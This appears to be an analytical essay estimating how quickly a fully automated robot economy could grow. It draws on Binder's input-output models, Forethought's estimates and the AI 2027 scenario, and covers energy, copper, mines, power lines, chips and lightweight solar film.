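Going off-grid solves most of the transmission problem. The zone needs no connection agreement, and its own lines are tens of kilometres long instead of hundreds. It still needs transformers and switchgear, but one planner can order thousands of identical units, which are easier for factories to make than the custom designs utilities usually buy. The panels and batteries are mass-produced too, so many crews can install them at once.

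With this design, the yearly case would need 24 to 50 such zones at the end of 2030, with as many panels as the world now installs in two to four years. By then it would be adding 870 to 1,800 GW of panels a year. Existing panel factories can make over 1,000 GW a year at full capacity, so they could meet this demand until some time between early 2030 and early 2031 if nobody else bought panels. After that, panel production would have to double every year. At the end of 2032 there would be 98 to 200 zones, and their panels would cover one to two times the area of Portugal.

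These numbers are too low for a robot economy that makes its own solar panels, because the demand estimate assumes today's mix of power plants, which takes much less energy to build than solar panels and batteries. The panels and batteries also require 90 to 190 kg of copper per robot, on top of the 350 to 1,050 kg in the rest of the supporting capital, though they replace some copper in ordinary power plants. Much lighter solar designs could reduce both the energy and the copper needed.

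The American zones in *AI 2027* would have a harder time getting solar panels than the Chinese ones. Factories in the United States can assemble roughly 60 GW of panels a year, enough for about one 10 GW zone, and they mostly use imported cells. The country could import more panels, but most of them come from China.

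## When every industry must grow at once, how long does the first doubling take?

If robots and AI could do all the work in the United States, energy output would take about four years to double and about two more to double again, according to Binder. After that, the economy could double roughly every year. The first doubling is slow because today's economy mostly makes goods and services for people. It has to expand the industries that make machines, metals and buildings before it can expand everything else.

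Those industries also depend on each other. A power plant needs copper, a copper smelter needs electricity, and both need machines made of steel. An input-output model shows how fast they can all grow together.

### An economy of steel and machines

Suppose an economy has only two industries, a steelworks and a machine works, and robots do all the labour for free. A new machine contains 10 tonnes of steel. One machine in the steelworks makes 20 tonnes of steel a year, and three machines in the machine works make four new machines a year.

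Four new machines need 40 tonnes of steel, which keeps two machines busy in the steelworks. Another three have to work in the machine works. So five machines make four new ones a year, and the economy can grow at a rate of

4 ÷ 5 = 0.8 a year.

New machines start work at once, so growth compounds continuously. At a growth rate of 0.8 per year, the stock doubles in 0.693 ÷ 0.8 = 0.87 years, or about ten and a half months. If a tenth of the machines wore out each year, the rate would fall to 0.7.

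This is the economy's maximum growth rate, also called the Von Neumann growth rate. To reach it, the economy must reinvest everything it makes and have the right mix of industries, which here means two machines in the steelworks for every three in the machine works.

Now suppose the economy starts with the wrong mix. People have been using most of the steel for cars and houses, so 80 machines are in the steelworks and only 20 in the machine works. Those 20 can make just 27 new machines a year. The fastest plan is to put every new machine into the machine works until it has 120, which takes

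ln 6 ÷ 1.33 = 1.3 years.

Steel output doesn't rise during that time, and by the end the machine works uses all of it. Both industries can grow together at 0.8 a year only after that point. Steel output doubles for the first time after 2.2 years, but the second doubling takes only ten and a half months.

Delays also lower the maximum growth rate. If every new machine took a year to enter service, the economy would have to start building today the machines it will need in a year. At growth rate g, that is e^g times as many as it needs now. The rate then has to satisfy g × e^g = 0.8, which gives a growth rate of 0.49 per year and a doubling time of 17 months.

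With hundreds of industries, the same balance becomes

x = A·x + D·x + g·K·x.

Here x lists what each industry makes in a year. A·x is what the industries use up in making it, D·x replaces worn-out equipment, and K·x is all the equipment and buildings they need. The last term is the new capital that lets every industry grow at rate g. In the example, the line for machines reads 4 = g × (2 + 3), since nothing wears out and no industry uses up machines as an ingredient. A computer searches for outputs that satisfy every line at once, and only one growth rate allows this with every output above zero.

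### How fast American industry could copy itself

In Part 1 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder solves this equation for 398 American industries, using government tables for 2017. The capital totals about $34 trillion and includes private equipment and buildings as well as roads, water systems and public power companies.

To replace the workers, Binder adds one industry that makes robots at $30,000 each and another that runs data centres. The data centres are based on the same computing estimate that gave 0.4 kW per robot. Every other industry has to buy robots and computing in proportion to the labour it used before.

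| Growth rate per year | Plants as now | Full use of current shifts | Day and night, with stops | Every hour of the week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| With the cost of robots and computing | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| With twice the capital for mining and fuel | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| With construction and delivery lags | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
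| Doubling time with all of these | 1.5 years | 1.3 years | 1.2 years | 9 months |

Each row includes the costs from the rows above it. The "day and night" column is based on what American plant managers say they could produce in a national emergency, with normal stops for maintenance, tool changes and cooling. The last column assumes no stops, so it is a theoretical limit. Binder expects a robot economy to fall between the two, because robots could change tools and repair machines faster than people.

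Labour costs hardly affect the doubling time. Even if robots and computing cost ten times as much, the economy would still double in a year and a half with plants running day and night, before allowing for mining and lags. In the fastest-growing mix, robots make up only 1.4% of output and data centres 0.5%. In the tonnage estimates, too, the supporting capital contains far more metal than the robots.

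In the mix of industries that grows fastest, machinery's share of output rises from 1.1% today to 17%, primary metals' from 0.6% to 7%, and construction's from under 5% to almost 20%. These shares use current prices, which would change a great deal, but they show which industries have to expand most.

The model assumes that machines wear out at the same rate however heavily they are used. If wear rose in proportion to use, the growth rate would fall by about 0.025 in the "day and night" column and 0.09 in the last one.

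*The AI Industrial Explosion* assumes an average lag of one month for equipment and six months for buildings and other structures. Materials go into a factory gradually, so the average lag is about half the construction time, and a six-month lag means a year of construction. Longer lags slow growth less than one might expect. If the average lag were two years for structures and six months for equipment, the rate in the second row would fall from 0.79 to 0.46, and the economy would still double every year and a half.

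All these rates assume that people consume nothing from the automated economy. When Binder models a planner who weighs consuming now against consuming more later, using standard economic assumptions, the doubling time rises to 2.2 years with plants running day and night and 1.2 years with no stops. In Binder's simpler version, the economy reinvests half its output and doubles every 20 months.

Competition could push investment higher. If two countries start with equal output and can grow at up to 0.8 a year, and one reinvests everything while the other reinvests half, the first has about twice the second's output after two years. *AI 2027* describes this kind of race between the American and Chinese zones.

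### Without fossil fuels, and outside the United States

An economy that ran entirely on electricity would grow more slowly, because solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants need more capital than gas and coal plants for the same output. The rates below assume that plants run day and night, and do not account for lags. The columns use official US cost projections for each technology.

| Power supply | 2023 costs | 2030 costs | 2035 costs | Doubling time at 2030 costs |
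|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar, no storage | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 1.0 years |
| Wind | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 1.1 years |
| Nuclear | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 1.4 years |
| Solar with four-hour batteries | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 1.5 years |

With today's power supply, the growth rate is 0.79. Doubling the capital for mining and fuel, as in the earlier table, lowers it to 0.70. If oil and gas extraction needed five times as much capital, fossil fuels would still allow a rate of 0.58, higher than either nuclear power or solar with batteries. For an electrified economy at today's costs, Binder expects doubling times closer to two years than to one. The headline rate of 0.59 is therefore too high for an economy that gives up fossil fuels soon.

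Batteries are a weak point in these estimates. Binder agreed with a reader that four hours of storage would not make solar power reliable. The planned Masdar solar plant in Abu Dhabi needs batteries that can supply its constant output for 19 hours. The gap may be smaller than it sounds, because the panels would produce that much energy in less than four hours at their noon output. But Abu Dhabi is unusually sunny, and most zones in the United States or China would need more storage, or gas plants for cloudy weeks.

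As a check on the American data, Binder ran a coarser version of the model, with 45 industries, on 18 rich countries. Britain and Ireland gave implausibly high growth rates because of problems in their statistics. With free labour and current plant hours, the other 16 averaged 0.54 a year, a doubling time of 1.3 years. Germany was slowest at 0.39 and France fastest at 0.68. The United States was also at 0.54, a little below its 0.61 in the detailed model, because grouping industries hides some of the fastest ones.

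The comparison leaves out China, which would probably host many of the robot factories, because Binder could not find reliable data for it. Binder expects somewhat faster growth there. Chinese industries use more labour and less capital for the same output, so cheap robots would help them more.

### Forethought's shorter route

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* bases its estimate of about a year on how long a dollar of physical capital takes to produce a dollar of value added, without using tables of industries. Value added is the value of what an industry makes minus the value of what it buys from other industries. If robots do all the work and the owners reinvest everything, the time needed to produce that dollar determines how fast capital can double.

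In Binder's figures for the United States, $34 trillion of capital produced about $19.5 trillion of output in 2017, so each dollar of capital took 1.7 years to produce a dollar of value added. If all of this output were reinvested, capital would grow at 19.5 ÷ 34 = 0.57 a year and double every 1.2 years, before subtracting wear. The full model gives a similar rate, 0.61, for free labour and current plant hours, so the ratio of output to capital accounts for most of the result. The detailed tables mainly show which industries have to grow.

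Some readers objected that the estimate ignores raw materials. Its authors replied that it already includes the cost of resources, because some of the capital it counts is in mines. One can imagine using the world's whole capital stock only to mine materials and build factories, and ask how long it would take to copy itself. They expect new deposits and substitutes to offset rising prices. *The Industrial Explosion* argues that resource shortages have never capped economic growth before. One reader answered that they did for most of human history, because the food supply limited how many people could live and work.

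The authors' reply is right about costs but barely addresses timing. A reader raised the timing problem for mines, which have to go where the ore is and take years to open. One author answered that a three-year construction time doesn't limit the economy to one doubling every three years, because builders could start enough mines to multiply capacity eightfold every three years while everything else doubled each year.

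That would work in an economy that had already been growing this fast for several years. At any moment, such an economy would have seven times as much mining capacity under construction as in operation. Today's economy has far less under construction, so growth in the first few years would be slower than any steady growth rate suggests.

### A simple formula for the first doubling

Imagine that investors start building a fully automated sector alongside the existing economy. The new sector reinvests everything it makes, so its capital K grows at the maximum rate g. The existing economy, with yearly output Y, adds a share s of that output each year:

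growth in K per year = g × K + s × Y.

If the sector starts with no capital, then after t years it has

K = (s × Y ÷ g) × (e^(g × t) − 1).

Total output has doubled once the new sector makes as much as the old economy. If each unit of yearly output needs v units of capital, that takes K = v × Y. Putting this into the equation and solving for t gives

time to double = (1 ÷ g) × ln(1 + g × v ÷ s).

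The United States has roughly three dollars of capital, including housing, for every dollar of yearly output. It puts about 13% of its output into physical capital, much of which only replaces what wears out. The next table uses v = 3 and three of Binder's growth rates. The lowest, 0.32, allows for consumption.

| Years to double total output | g = 0.32 | g = 0.59 | g = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13% of output invested | 6.6 | 4.5 | 3.3 |
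| 1% invested | 14 | 8.8 | 6.0 |
| 0.1% invested | 21 | 12.7 | 8.4 |

Even if all of today's investment went to the automated sector, the first doubling would take at least three years. Investing far less delays it by only a few years, because the automated sector soon grows mainly by reinvesting its own output. At a growth rate of 0.59 per year, each tenfold cut in outside investment adds about four years. Once total output has doubled, the next doubling takes less than two years if the existing economy keeps investing 13%.

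The formula slightly overstates how much capital an automated economy needs. Such an economy needs no new homes for workers and can run its plants at night, so v might be closer to 1.5. With 13% invested and a growth rate of 0.59, the first doubling would then come about a year sooner.

It is also too optimistic because it treats all capital as interchangeable. Money that people now spend on restaurant meals cannot buy more machine tools if the machine-tool makers are already working at full capacity.

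### The transition, industry by industry

Binder therefore also models the transition with 71 separate industries. A planner decides at each moment how much each industry makes and where new capital goes. Consumption and foreign trade stay at today's levels.

A planner with a distant enough goal should first move to the fastest-growing mix of industries, whatever the planner eventually wants to make. Economists call this the turnpike theorem, because a driver on a long journey will go out of the way to reach a motorway.

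If new capital starts work immediately, machinery and primary metals double within months. They make up so little of today's output that the planner can expand them several times over with resources from the rest of the economy. Construction takes longer. Energy is the slowest to double of the industries that matter for growth, because it is already large and power plants need a lot of capital for each dollar of output. Since every industry needs energy, Binder uses the output of utilities (electricity, gas and water companies) to measure the size of the whole economy.

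| Years until energy output reaches | Free labour, plants as now | Robots and computing at cost, plants as now | Robots and computing at cost, plants day and night |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times today's | 4.1 | 4.3 | 2.4 |
| 4 times | 5.8 | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| 8 times | 7.2 | 7.7 | 4.9 |

By the third doubling, the economy has nearly reached the fastest-growing mix, and its doubling time is close to the long-run minimum. As in the steel and machines example, most of the delay comes from starting with the wrong mix. Running plants day and night shortens the first doubling by almost two years, much more than free labour would.

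It is unrealistic to assume that new capital works immediately. New steelworks take one to four years to build, so metal output could double within months only if half the existing plants were idle. Binder assumes average lags of half a year for structures and a tenth of a year for equipment, which lengthens the first doubling of energy output from 2.4 years to about four.

The next table shows how many years energy output takes to reach twice and then four times today's level under different combinations of lags and investment limits, with plants running day and night. The planner can invest less than the limit to keep people's consumption from falling below today's level.

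| Most that the economy invests | No lag | Half-year lag | One-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 2.4, then 3.8 | 4.1, then 6.0 | 5.6, then 7.8 |
| 50% of output | 2.6, then 4.5 | 4.3, then 6.6 | 5.8, then 8.4 |
| 30% of output | 3.8, then 6.6 | 5.3, then 8.5 | 6.7, then over 10 |

A one-year lag delays the first doubling by about three years. Halving investment delays it by only a few months, because for the first few years the economy can't build machines and power plants fast enough to use all the savings. Binder finds that investing more than about 70% of output makes no difference.

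The top row is not very realistic. It would mean investing over 60% of output by the second year and nearly 90% by the fourth, while output multiplied and people got none of the increase. The United States now invests about 18% of its output.

Binder also tested whether the planner could speed up growth by taking apart existing buildings and machines and reusing their components. This saved a few months at most, even when nearly everything was reusable. Most existing capital either makes things people need or is housing, which is of little use for building factories. Converting the world's car plants would also give the robots a head start of a few months.

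### How many robots this would mean

Without construction lags, and with plants running day and night, the model economy passes 20 million robots in about the fourth year and has hundreds of millions by the eighth. By then, the robot stock is doubling about once a year.

The yearly case reaches almost the same numbers much earlier. It starts with 17 million robots at the end of 2028 and reaches 277 million four years later. In *AI 2027*, AI surpasses the best humans in every field by mid-2028. If full automation began then and the American economy followed Binder's path, it would have about 20 million robots in mid-2032, compared with about 190 million in the yearly case.

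Part of the gap comes from modelling only one country. The United States makes roughly a sixth of the world's manufactured goods. If every country followed the same path at the same time, the world would have about 120 million robots in mid-2032, still fewer than in the yearly case. The zones in *AI 2027* can buy from the whole world, but the other countries are unlikely to all redirect their industries at once.

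Judging by the model, a robot stock of a given size could also need far more energy than estimated for the three cases. In the model, American energy output has quadrupled by about the fourth year. If electricity rises in step, that adds around 13,000 TWh a year, or 650 MWh for each of the 20 million robots. The estimates for the yearly case at the end of 2032 come to less than 100 MWh per robot, even including power for ordinary factory machines.

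Some of this difference arises because American industry uses much more energy per worker than the world average, and because the fastest-growing mix favours heavy industries with few workers. But the gap is so large that the lower electricity estimates are probably too low for a robot economy that copies American plants.

### What the averages hide

Binder's figures come from 2017, before the boom in AI data centres. The government surveys businesses only every five years and takes several more years to assemble the tables. Binder argues that the old data make the estimate conservative, because American factories organised production around expensive human workers. A later part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* allows production methods to change and puts the maximum rate at 1 to 2 a year.

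Grouping industries together is a more serious problem. Even in the detailed model, each of the 398 industries uses the capital-to-output ratio of one of about 70 larger groups. The transition model has only 71 industries, and at that level American statistics treat all mining except oil and gas as a single industry. The planner can therefore expand copper production by redirecting the output of coal mines and gravel pits. In reality, a shortage of copper ore could delay the production of transformers and motors even if gravel were plentiful.

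The model also treats time roughly, with one lag for structures and another for equipment, or a single lag for everything in the transition. Knowledge Problem's *Booming AI Demand Collides With the Grid* puts the time needed for a new high-voltage line at seven to ten years or more. Even without counting exploration and permits, a copper mine takes 2.4 years to build, and no other investment can replace its output in the meantime.

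A few slow projects would do little harm in an economy that was already growing fast, because planners could start them early, but in the first doubling they can delay everything that depends on them. The one-year column in the table is therefore probably a better guide than the half-year one. In that column, the first doubling of energy output takes between five and a half and seven years.

### Could chips hold everything back?

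Several readers of Binder's work thought advanced computer chips would be the hardest part of the economy to double every year. Chip plants are among the most complicated factories, and only one company makes the machines that print the finest patterns.

Binder, posting as djbinder, replied that chips are too small a share of the capital to hold back growth, and that planners could compensate for long lead times by expanding the industry in advance. He also admitted that he had not studied chips in detail, and that a bottleneck might be hidden inside a larger industry in the tables. He assumed that AI workers need about as much computing as a human brain. He accepted that if they needed a thousand times more, computing could hold growth back strongly, at least until AI became more efficient.

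One reader was not persuaded, because a small share of spending is weak evidence of how fast an industry can expand. If money can't shorten the lead times, waiting for a cheap component can hold up production of an expensive machine. The reader also thought chips might become the bottleneck only after about the fourth doubling.

A rough count supports the later date. In the yearly case, robot production reaches 192 million a year at the end of 2032. If every 32 robots need one server with eight AI chips, that production would require 48 million AI chips a year. That is several times what the industry made in 2025, but the industry has seven years to grow. At the high end of Carlsmith's range for the human brain's computing power, the robots would need a hundred times as many chips, and the yearly case would be impossible because there would be too few. Robots would also compete for chips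 with every other use of AI. Older kinds of chip, which control motors and batteries, are easier to make in new places.

Binder gives the objection more weight in Part 4 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, accepting that chips and robots might limit growth more than energy does because their supply chains are much longer.

### A perfect planner and the last human tasks

The transition model is a best case, because its planner knows in advance what every industry will need and never orders the wrong machine. Real investors would take time to realise that the growth was coming, and some would expand cautiously, as the makers of gas turbines do now. The AI that plans the zones in *AI 2027* is as close to Binder's planner as any scenario gets, but it controls only the zones and has to buy from the rest of the world.

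One error makes the estimated transition too long rather than too short. The model starts from the economy of 2017, but companies would probably have expanded their production of robots, chips and power equipment before AI could do every job.

An Effective Altruism Forum user who shared Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), a podcast interview with Binder, commented that the analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but provide very little evidence of how likely it is. This is fair, because the calculation assumes full automation.

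Economists who expect slower growth mostly reject that starting point. Jones and Tonetti (2026) argue in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* that "weak links" will restrain growth. Production combines many tasks, so the tasks that machines still do badly limit total output, however good machines become at the rest. In one version of their model, AI raises output by only 4% by 2040 and 19% by 2060.

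Binder answers that even if people still had to do one task in twenty, workers freed from the other nineteen could switch to it. Production could then grow about twenty-fold, or more than four doublings, before it ran short of people. This works only if those workers can learn the remaining task and are willing to do it where the factories are.

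## How far could AI planning and new designs shorten the delays?

If nobody had to wait for permits or money and robot crews worked around the clock, a copper mine on a well-explored deposit could probably be ready in about ten months, and a long power line in about eight. Both figures are judgements, because nobody has built a mine or a power line this way. New designs could shorten the delays even more. Binder has sketched a solar power system so light that it would take only about ten days to generate as much energy as was used to build it, compared with about a year for today's panels. Engineers have yet to develop several of its parts.

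A project's duration includes planning (such as surveys, design and scheduling), physical work, and waiting for permits, loans or the end of lawsuits. Gorgian notes in *Delivering the Energy Transition* that design, permits and purchasing happen one after another, so projects take from two or three years for a large battery to over ten for a large reactor. A superintelligent planner could do the planning in days, and a zone that waives ordinary rules would remove most of the waiting. How much time this saves depends on how long the physical work takes.

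### A copper mine

A copper mine takes 17.5 years on average from discovery to first output, including about 2.4 years of construction. Both figures come from measured projects, but the stage times below are judgements. The stages overlap, so the rows don't add up to the totals.

| Stage | Mostly | Usual time | Shortest plausible time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drilling to measure the deposit | Physical work, with long pauses | 4–8 years | 4 months, or none if already done |
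| Ore tests and engineering design | Thinking | 2–4 years | 1 month |
| Permits, land and finance | Waiting | 3–8 years | None |
| Removing the rock above the ore | Physical work | 1–2 years | 5 months |
| Building the mill, power and water supply | Physical work | 2–3 years | 9 months |
| **Total to first output** | | **17.5 years** | **10–14 months** |
| Climb to full output | Physical work | 1–3 more years | 3–6 more months |

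Many of the physical stages are slow only because few machines work on them. Measuring a large deposit might take 300 km of drill holes. One rig drilling 50 metres a day would need over sixteen years, but fifty rigs could finish in four months. An open pit might have 150 million tonnes of barren rock above the ore. A truck that carries 300 tonnes per trip and makes forty trips moves 12,000 tonnes a day, so 85 trucks could remove the rock in about five months.

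The mill probably determines how quickly the plant can be built, because its grinding drums can be over ten metres across and their parts take months to cast and machine. The nine-month estimate assumes that crews work around the clock and assemble much of the plant off site while others pour the foundations.

Extra crews help much less underground, because only a few machines fit at the bottom of a shaft. A shaft typically gets two to four metres deeper each day, so reaching ore a kilometre down takes around a year. Preparing the ore body for mining can start only after that.

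A mine ordered in mid-2028 could open in spring 2029 instead of around the end of 2030. During those ten months, the robot stock would grow by about 80% in the yearly case and tenfold in the fast case. But the ten-month schedule assumes a single mine that gets every machine as soon as it is needed. A hundred such mines started together would need 8,500 of the largest trucks, and truck makers would have to build new factories first.

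### A power line

Waiting makes up even more of the schedule for an American power line. Getting a permit takes six and a half years on average, and over ten for some projects, according to Atlantic Council's *Expanding transmission infrastructure to achieve low cost reliable and abundant energy* (2026). Resources for the Future's *Transmission 102* says a developer needs approval from federal, state and local agencies as well as private landowners. Regions also have to agree on who pays, and a dispute over this can be enough to end a project. According to the IEA, planning, permitting and building new grid infrastructure takes 5 to 15 years.

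Transmission lines in China give a good measure of how long the physical work takes. The government approved a line from Hami in Xinjiang to the city of Chongqing in July 2023, and construction began in August, according to Seetao. CGTN (2025) reported that the 2,260 km line was operating by 10 June 2025, about 22 months after work began. On another long line, from Ningxia to Hunan, crews connected the Hubei section after 18 months, according to Power Line's *SGCC advances three ±800 UHVDC projects across China* (2025).

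| Stage | Mostly | Usual time | Shortest plausible time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveying and choosing a route | Thinking | 1–2 years (judgement) | 2 weeks (judgement) |
| Permits, land and disputes over cost | Waiting | 6.5 years in the United States | None |
| Obtaining large transformers | Waiting | Up to 4 years | 3 months to make one |
| Building and testing the line | Physical work | 22 months in China | 7–8 months (judgement) |

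With enough crews, the length of the line should have little effect on construction time, because robots could work on nearly all of its thousands of towers at the same time. The slowest part would then probably be the converter stations at the two ends, which change alternating current to direct current and back. Their builders have to lay foundations, install large transformers and test everything at full voltage.

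Buyers wait up to four years for a large transformer, but *The AI Industrial Explosion* puts the time to make one at three months. The rest of the wait is mainly time in the queue. The IEA finds that average waits have almost doubled since 2021, and manufacturing is unlikely to have become twice as slow.

Binder leaves such queues out of the growth model because they depend on the number of orders rather than the time needed to make each unit. That is reasonable for an economy that has been growing fast for years. At the start, though, queues form because there are too few transformer factories. A zone could pay to go first, but then its suppliers and competitors would wait longer. Planning can't remove that delay until new factories open.

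### What shorter delays are worth

The effect of a one-year delay on the economy of steel and machines follows from a more general equation. If each unit of capital makes r units of new capital a year, and new capital starts work after τ years, the growth rate g satisfies

g = r × e^(−g × τ).

The faster the economy grows, the more a given delay costs.

| Doubling time | No delay | Half-year delay | One-year delay |
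|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.8 (close to today's methods) | 10 months | 14 months | 17 months |
| r = 1.6 | 5 months | 8.5 months | 11 months |
| r = 8 | 1 month | 3.5 months | 5 months |

Making capital ten times as productive makes the economy double ten times as fast if there is no delay, but only a little more than three times as fast if there is a one-year delay. Better designs therefore speed up growth more when construction is also faster.

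For the detailed model, Binder assumes that AI removes all regulatory delays and shortens each physical stage to the fastest time anyone has demonstrated. Concrete still has to harden, furnace linings have to cure, and chip plants still need time to reduce the number of faulty chips they make. With these remaining delays, today's production methods allow a growth rate of 0.68 a year, which means doubling about once a year.

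### Factories without people

An automated factory could also leave out much of what today's factories contain, because offices, payroll departments, parking, lunches and the cabs on mobile machines exist for human workers. When Binder removes these costs, the growth rate rises to 0.88, with the largest savings coming from offices. Binder is more confident in this change than in any of the others.

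The next improvements are less certain. In a typical manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile produces about 50% more than the average plant from the same inputs. Binder assumes that good management could close only about a third of that gap, since the rest reflects prices, location and errors in the data. Robots and computing would also cost about 8% of the wages they replace, so factories could use more labour and fewer expensive machines. The evidence for this substitution comes from wage changes far smaller than a 92% fall.

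Factories could also use cheaper equipment that wears out sooner. If the economy doubles every year, it grows a billion-fold in thirty years. A machine that lasts thirty years would be a negligible part of the capital stock for nearly all that time, so paying extra for durability makes little sense. Estimates of how much cheaper the equipment could get are largely guesses. The upper limits in the model are engineering estimates by the AI model Claude and are not based on measurements.

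Using older production methods could also save capital. Since 1947, American industry has replaced workers with machines, which raises output per worker but requires more capital per tonne of steel or aluminium. If labour were free, the 1947 economy could have grown more than twice as fast as the 2017 economy. Binder uses a computer to choose the best production method from 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 or 2017 for each of 97 goods that are similar enough to compare across those years, but keeps the 2017 methods for robots and chips.

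| Changes, with AI-shortened delays | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.68 | 12 months |
| No capital or services for people | 0.88 | 9.5 months |
| Better management, cheaper equipment and more labour as well | 1.28–1.41 | 6–6.5 months |
| No capital or services for people, and older methods for the most comparable goods | 1.12 | 7.5 months |
| No capital or services for people, older methods for all 97 goods, better management and cheaper equipment | 1.69–1.84 | 4.5–5 months |

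The last row is the least certain. The model compares many machines by inflation-adjusted sales instead of tonnes or kilowatt-hours, so it may count a simpler old machine as equal to a better new one. Even the highest rate is below the 2.8 a year required in the fast case.

The same changes would reduce the metal needed per robot, though by less than the growth rates suggest, because the earlier metal estimates already left out offices. A saving of about 30% would delay the metal shortages in the yearly case by about six months.

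A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* suggests making everything smaller. Many industrial processes run about five times as fast in a machine shop built at a fifth of the usual size, and the reader estimates that such a shop could copy itself in about five weeks. Once there were enough small machines, they could build larger ones. The reader admits that ovens and electric motors don't speed up this way, and the estimate leaves out the mines and power plants that supply the shop.

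### Why energy payback time limits growth

A power system with an energy payback time of P years can't grow faster than

g = 1 ÷ P,

even if all its output goes into building more of itself. Its shortest possible doubling time is 0.693 × P. A payback time of one year therefore rules out doubling in less than about eight months.

The next table compares today's energy supply with that of an economy run entirely on electricity from present-day solar panels. Both columns exclude construction delays and capital that serves only human workers.

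| | Today's energy supply | All-electric, with solar panels |
|---|---|---|
| Payback time of the power sector | 0.08 years | 1.6 years |
| Limit on growth from that sector alone | 12 a year | 0.64 a year |
| Maximum growth rate of the whole economy | 1.15 a year | 0.48 a year |
| Doubling time of the whole economy | 7 months | 17 months |

With today's energy supply, the power sector alone would allow much faster growth than the economy can reach, because the economy also has to copy its buildings, machine tools and steelworks. With solar panels the two rates are close, so better panels would speed up the whole economy. But even if energy took no effort to produce, the first economy's growth rate would rise only from 1.15 to about 1.5 per year, which means doubling in five and a half months.

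### Solar panels that last one year

Today's solar panels have heavy glass and frames to survive decades outdoors. Binder asks how light a solar power system could be if it had to last only a year. In *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), Epoch AI calls this the only public example it knows of someone working out a specific future technology with explicit assumptions about AI labour.

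The panel is a plastic film, like the sheeting that farmers spread over soil. Robots would unroll it on the ground and fasten it with steel staples. It contains two layers of perovskites, crystals that absorb light so strongly that each layer needs to be only half a micrometre thick. The upper layer absorbs visible light and the lower one near-infrared. A square metre weighs 100 grams, compared with about 11 kg for an ordinary panel.

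At a sunny site, sunlight averages about 200 watts per square metre over day and night. A film with 25% efficiency would deliver 40 watts after losses from dust and heat. Making a square metre takes 4.08 million joules, about half of it for the plastic, so the film repays its own energy in

4,080,000 ÷ 40 = 102,000 seconds, or 28 hours.

The rest of the system takes longer. Iron-air batteries supply the power at night. They turn iron ore into metallic iron as they charge, and the iron rusts again as they discharge. They return only about 55% of the energy they take in, but the ore costs almost nothing. Judging by the energy needed to build them, they hold about twelve hours of average output, which is enough for a night but not for a cloudy week.

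| Days of output needed to repay | On site | With a 1,000 km line | With a 3,000 km line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panels | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| Cables, converters and power line | 0.8 | 6.6 | 23.8 |
| Batteries | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Total | 4.3 | 10.4 | 28.4 |

At long distances, the power line takes the most energy to build, mainly for aluminium wire and steel towers. This is another reason to put factories next to their solar panels. At 1,000 km, leaving out the batteries would raise the payback time to 12.3 days, because the line would need about 2.5 times as much wire to carry the full midday peak.

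These figures don't include the energy needed to build the factories that make the parts. When an economy grows this fast, most of its factories are new and have had little time to repay their own energy. At a growth rate of g per day, their average age is 1 ÷ g days. For the 1,000 km system, Binder's estimates lead to

g × (10.4 + 154 × g) = 1.

The solution is a growth rate of 0.054 a day, or a doubling time of 13 days. Allowing for the time to process materials and build the factories raises the doubling time to 16 days.

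Aluminium smelting adds the most to the factory term. A smelting cell takes 2.6 trillion joules to build and makes about 810 tonnes of aluminium a year. Producing that much metal takes 62 trillion joules, so the cell has to run for about 16 days before the energy used to make its aluminium equals the energy used to build it. Tower factories and power electronics plants add the next most.

The sixteen-day doubling time also depends on robots building most factories in two to three weeks and aluminium cells in up to five weeks. These times are Claude's estimates too. The quickest aluminium smelters so far took about a year to build. If every factory took a year, the equation would give a doubling time of about seven weeks, still much faster than the rest of the economy could grow, though the first factories would not open for a year.

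### Less copper, more iodine

Binder also calculates the materials needed to supply 18 terawatts, roughly the world's present energy use. The reserves and quantities below come from that calculation, and the last column uses approximate figures for current world output.

| Million tonnes | Needed for 18 terawatts | Reserves | Years of current output needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron | 495 | 87,000 | 0.3 |
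| Copper | 15.9 | 980 | 0.7 |
| Tin | 0.22 | 6 | 0.7 |
| Nickel | 4.7 | 140 | 1.2 |
| Iodine | 1.6 | 6.3 | About 50 |
| Caesium | 0.06 | At most 0.19 | Very many |

With the film design, supplying a constant 10 GW would take about 9,000 tonnes of copper. Supplying the same power with ten copies of the solar plant that Masdar is building in Abu Dhabi would take 260,000 tonnes. The yearly case needs between 980 and 2,000 GW at the end of 2032, so the film design would reduce the copper for its power supply from 25–52 million tonnes to 1–2 million.

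Iodine and caesium, which both go into the light-absorbing layers, would be harder to get. Reserves are large enough for 18 terawatts, but output would have to rise enormously because the chemical industry now uses these elements in small amounts. Even 2 terawatts would use about five years of current iodine output. Iodine comes mostly from brines and Chilean salt deposits, and expanding that industry should be easier than opening copper mines.

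A system that lasts only a year also needs constant replacement. Each replacement takes only 10.4 days of energy output, less than 3% of a year's, but robots would have to collect and recycle enormous areas of used film.

### Could AI do decades of engineering in a year?

Binder allows for decades of engineering progress in the design, parts of which don't yet exist at scale. Perovskite cells with two absorbing layers have reached 28% efficiency in laboratories, but nobody mass-produces them as a film that survives a year outdoors. The batteries need a catalyst that works for a year, or 8,760 hours, and researchers have run it for only hundreds of hours. If it can't last that long, simpler catalysts would lower the battery's efficiency only from 55% to about 50%.

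Development could be fast because research has always been short of skilled people, and AIs could fill that shortage. Epoch AI quotes the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, who expects a vast population of superhuman AIs to invent technologies far more radical than this one within a year or two. Binder also expects AI minds to greatly outnumber human minds after a few doublings of the economy, and their inventions to change production further. Solar films suit this kind of research well because a test cell can be the size of a coin, so robots could make and compare thousands of recipes at once.

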